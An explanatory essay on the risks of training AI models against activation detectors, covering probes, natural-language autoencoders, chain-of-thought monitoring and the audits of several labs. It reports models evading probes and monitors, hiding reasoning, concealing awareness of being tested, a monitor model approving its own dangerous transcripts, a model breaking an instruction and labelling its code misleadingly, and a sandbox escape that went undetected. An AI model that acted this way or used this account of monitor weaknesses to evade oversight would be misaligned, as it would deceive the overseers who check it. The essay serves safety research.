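| Use of detectors | Deceptive models before the test | Share of these that the test catches | Deceptive models among those that pass |
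|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, used only for testing | 10% | 90% | 1.2% |
| The same detector for training and testing | 4% | 20% | 3.4% |
| One detector for training, an unaffected one for testing | 4% | 90% | 0.4% |

The second row illustrates the case for a ban. Training reduces the share of deceptive models, but a model that passes the test is almost three times as likely to be deceptive as before. To offset the damage to the test, training would have to reduce the deceptive share to about 1.4%. The third row shows what the developer could gain if a second detector kept working. The developer would benefit as long as that detector still caught more than about 73% of the deceptive models.

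Testing can also influence training if a failed test leads the developer to try again. In the first row, 1% of all models are deceptive and undetected. If the developer discards every model that fails and trains another in the same way, 1.2% of the released models are deceptive, so discarding failed models barely raises the rate of undetected deception. But if the developer changes the training after each failure, some of the changes may silence the detector without removing the deception.

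OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often the company's monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and using the results to decide whether to continue or modify a run. This puts far less pressure on a detector than including its score in the reward, since people make only a few such decisions. But the detector can still influence the final model, even if it never appears in the loss or the reward.

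### The case for experiments

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects to ruling out training on activations before anyone has done the experiments, though he doesn't claim it is safe. He argues that all training optimises a model to do well on some imperfect measure of what the developer wants. By convention, developers accept this for behaviour and avoid it for written reasoning. Nanda sees no fundamental reason why activations must be off limits, and thinks whether to train on them depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established.

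He also sees a potential benefit in using detectors in training. Developers need models to behave well in unusual situations where good behaviour is hard to specify precisely. Activations might show whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew that someone was watching. The outputs may look the same in both cases, so training that rewards only outputs would treat them the same.

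The risk of training on a model's activations may depend on what the training is for. Nanda expects little harm from using them to teach a model to write tidier code or adapt better to a user's language and culture. Using them to train a model to stop cheating on its tasks could be more damaging, because it might also make deception in general harder to detect. A blanket ban would treat these cases alike, although developers need an independent test for deception much more than they need one for tidy code.

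Nanda also questions how much developers would lose if training broke their detectors. In February 2026, he wrote that he didn't trust any existing lie detector and that Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports was still experimental. He thinks critics who show that training breaks a probe must also show either that the training failed to fix the behaviour or that the probe had served an important purpose. But Cundy and Gleave's experiments with reinforcement learning showed that an unreliable detector is also a poor training signal.

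Nanda expects the difficulty of changing a large training system to delay any use of these methods in frontier models. One commenter disagrees, estimating that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days' work. Nanda accepts that this would be much easier than passing gradients through the probe, but he still expects it to be annoying enough that developers would want a significant benefit first. Inconvenience is therefore a weak safeguard if training with a probe turns out to improve a product.

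### Does hiding from one detector defeat the others?

Much of the dispute is over whether a model that learns to evade one detector also evades the rest. Nanda points out that interpretability includes many methods, so if linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work. If all probes fail, researchers might still be able to use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. He lists it as an open question whether training against a probe would break such tools.

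Based on this possibility, Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and the company suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. The final test happens only once, before a model's release, and can use much more. Goodfire would run it with activation oracles and AI agents that spend a long time investigating the model.

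Goodfire admits that the two sets may not be independent. The most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, and a model that stopped fitting that assumption could defeat several of them at once. The company is more optimistic about activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns. It describes all such proposals as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model.

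There is some evidence that evasion carries over between similar detectors. Keenan and colleagues trained a backdoor to evade one activation detector, and it was also harder for three others to catch, though functional attribution still caught it. Training with one kind of probe and testing with another would therefore be a much weaker version of Goodfire's proposal than training with a probe and testing with a method based on the weights.

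Tools with different names may also rely on the same features. Mahmoud and colleagues used shared features to detect backdoors, and also removed those features during fine-tuning with CAFT. They report that removing them made backdoors much less successful. The method needed neither the trigger phrases nor examples of the poisoned data. But a backdoor that formed despite this training would probably have to work without those features, in which case a detector that relied on them would miss it, even though the detector's score was never part of the loss.

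The deception team at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is more hopeful about probes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). White-box tools, such as probes, read a model's internals. The team believes that in typical reinforcement learning, it is harder for models to evade probes than monitors that read their text. One reason is that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. The other is that models need their internal representations to work well, so suppressing them tends to make the model less capable, and learning entirely new ones late in training is difficult. The team reports that models showed surprisingly little tendency to evade probes in its experiments with automatically checked tasks.

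The second reason may offer more hope for new detectors than for old ones, because a model can keep a representation it needs while a particular probe stops reading it correctly, as happened in Jayabahu's game. If training against a probe usually has this effect, a developer could recover by fitting a new probe. But if it makes the information hard for any tool to read, Goodfire's division would fail.

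FAR.AI's team also shows why text monitors can't fully replace probes. It trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless the user entered a password. A monitor that questioned the model without the password got convincing denials. In another demonstration, a model used as a safety monitor judged almost all transcripts accurately but always approved transcripts in which it had itself given dangerous help. A linear probe has no goals, so it can't collude with the model in this way.

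### Anthropic's audits

Anthropic already reads activations when it audits models before release, which gives the argument about held-out tests practical importance. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes its natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate an activation vector into English. One module, the verbaliser *V*, turns an activation *h* into a description. Another, the reconstructor *R*, tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

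$$h \;\to\; V(h) \;\to\; \hat h = R(V(h))$$

Anthropic trains both modules with reinforcement learning to bring the reconstruction *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse. A developer doesn't have to decide in advance which property to look for, as they would with a probe, so they can find problems that nobody had thought of.

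In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a made-up scenario in which an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model refused to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of cases. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this.

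This matters because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. The Decoder also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, on models that wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed those remarks, the models took more covert actions. A developer could respond by penalising any sign of test awareness in the NLA's descriptions, but this might only make the awareness harder to read. More realistic tests would give the model less reason to suspect a test, and the developer could still use the NLA to check whether the change had worked.

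An audit of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found behavior closer to deception. Although instructed not to use macros or Python scripts, the model used Python and added a variable to its code stating that it had used no macro. Its written reasoning didn't mention an evaluator, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a possible attempt to evade detection.

NLAs also make many mistakes. They get the general topic right roughly 64% of the time, but specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Training rewards close reconstruction and doesn't directly check whether the description is true. Each NLA also reads only one layer and takes a lot of compute to run. Descriptions like those of Mythos Preview therefore need supporting evidence, which the misleading variable provides in this case.

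In a separate benchmark, auditing agents had to find out why a model behaved badly, without access to its training data. With NLAs, they found the underlying cause in 12% of runs, while agents that could only talk to the model or use sparse autoencoders almost never did. These results weaken Nanda's point that there is little to lose, although a tool that succeeds in 12% of runs is not enough on its own to certify a model. Anthropic plans to make NLAs a standard part of its audits before release, so damage to their readings would do more harm than it does now.

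### OpenAI's experience with written reasoning

OpenAI has already faced the same choice with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong optimisation pressure on this text, because a model in OpenAI's experiments had learned to hide its intentions. Developers may still want to remove offensive or dangerous passages before users see the reasoning. OpenAI suggests that a separate model could summarise or clean the text, so that the original model isn't trained to write differently.

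A developer can accidentally break a rule that keeps detectors out of training. During some reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, automated graders accidentally scored transcripts that included the chain of thought, and their scores contributed to the reward. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. A similar accident could happen with activation detectors if, for example, a developer discarded transcripts that a probe had flagged and later trained on the rest.

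OpenAI now evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). This could reveal an accident sooner, but it doesn't prevent models from becoming harder to monitor for other reasons. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could improve the second. The researchers call both imperfect measures, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

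Models can differ greatly in how well they alter their reasoning when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra complied with instructions to change its reasoning in particular ways in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it hides its reasoning on its own. OpenAI says it is exploring activation monitoring as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning.

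### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, reports a similar decline across developers. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might become harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than expected.

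The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads only written reasoning would miss such a calculation. Recent models were also better at leaving out parts of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

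AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

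These results concern actions and written reasoning, so they don't show that activation detectors are getting worse. Taylor, giving a personal view of the May report, thinks white-box tools can usually find hidden goals that researchers deliberately trained into today's models, if the models are aware of those goals. He warns that finding such goals may be an easy version of the problem. As text becomes less informative, activations become more useful as an independent check. Developers will also have more reason to train on them, because they may reveal misbehaviour that a grader can't see in the text.

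### Probes in OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI already uses probes to monitor its models. In a system the company described in October 2026, probes perform the first of several checks, according to Diario TI's article *OpenAI*. They scan activations for worrying patterns and pass suspicious cases to a language model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means many false alarms. It is still testing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

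OpenAI doesn't use the probes on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and sends those runs straight to the language-model reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, but doesn't make clear whether OpenAI wants to protect them from training. Monitoring a run with a probe would put pressure on the probe only if the results affected the reward or the choice of training data. OpenAI's 2025 recommendation covers the chain of thought and not activations, so it doesn't settle the question either.

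Where OpenAI does use the probes, it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the next check. This gives some protection against a silenced probe, because the sample doesn't depend on the activations. If the probe misses the same behaviour in *n* separate cases, the chance that at least one reaches the next check is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one case, about 51% for 14 and about 90% for 45. Random sampling can therefore reveal a common behaviour that the probes miss, if the next check recognises it, but would probably miss a model that misbehaves only once.
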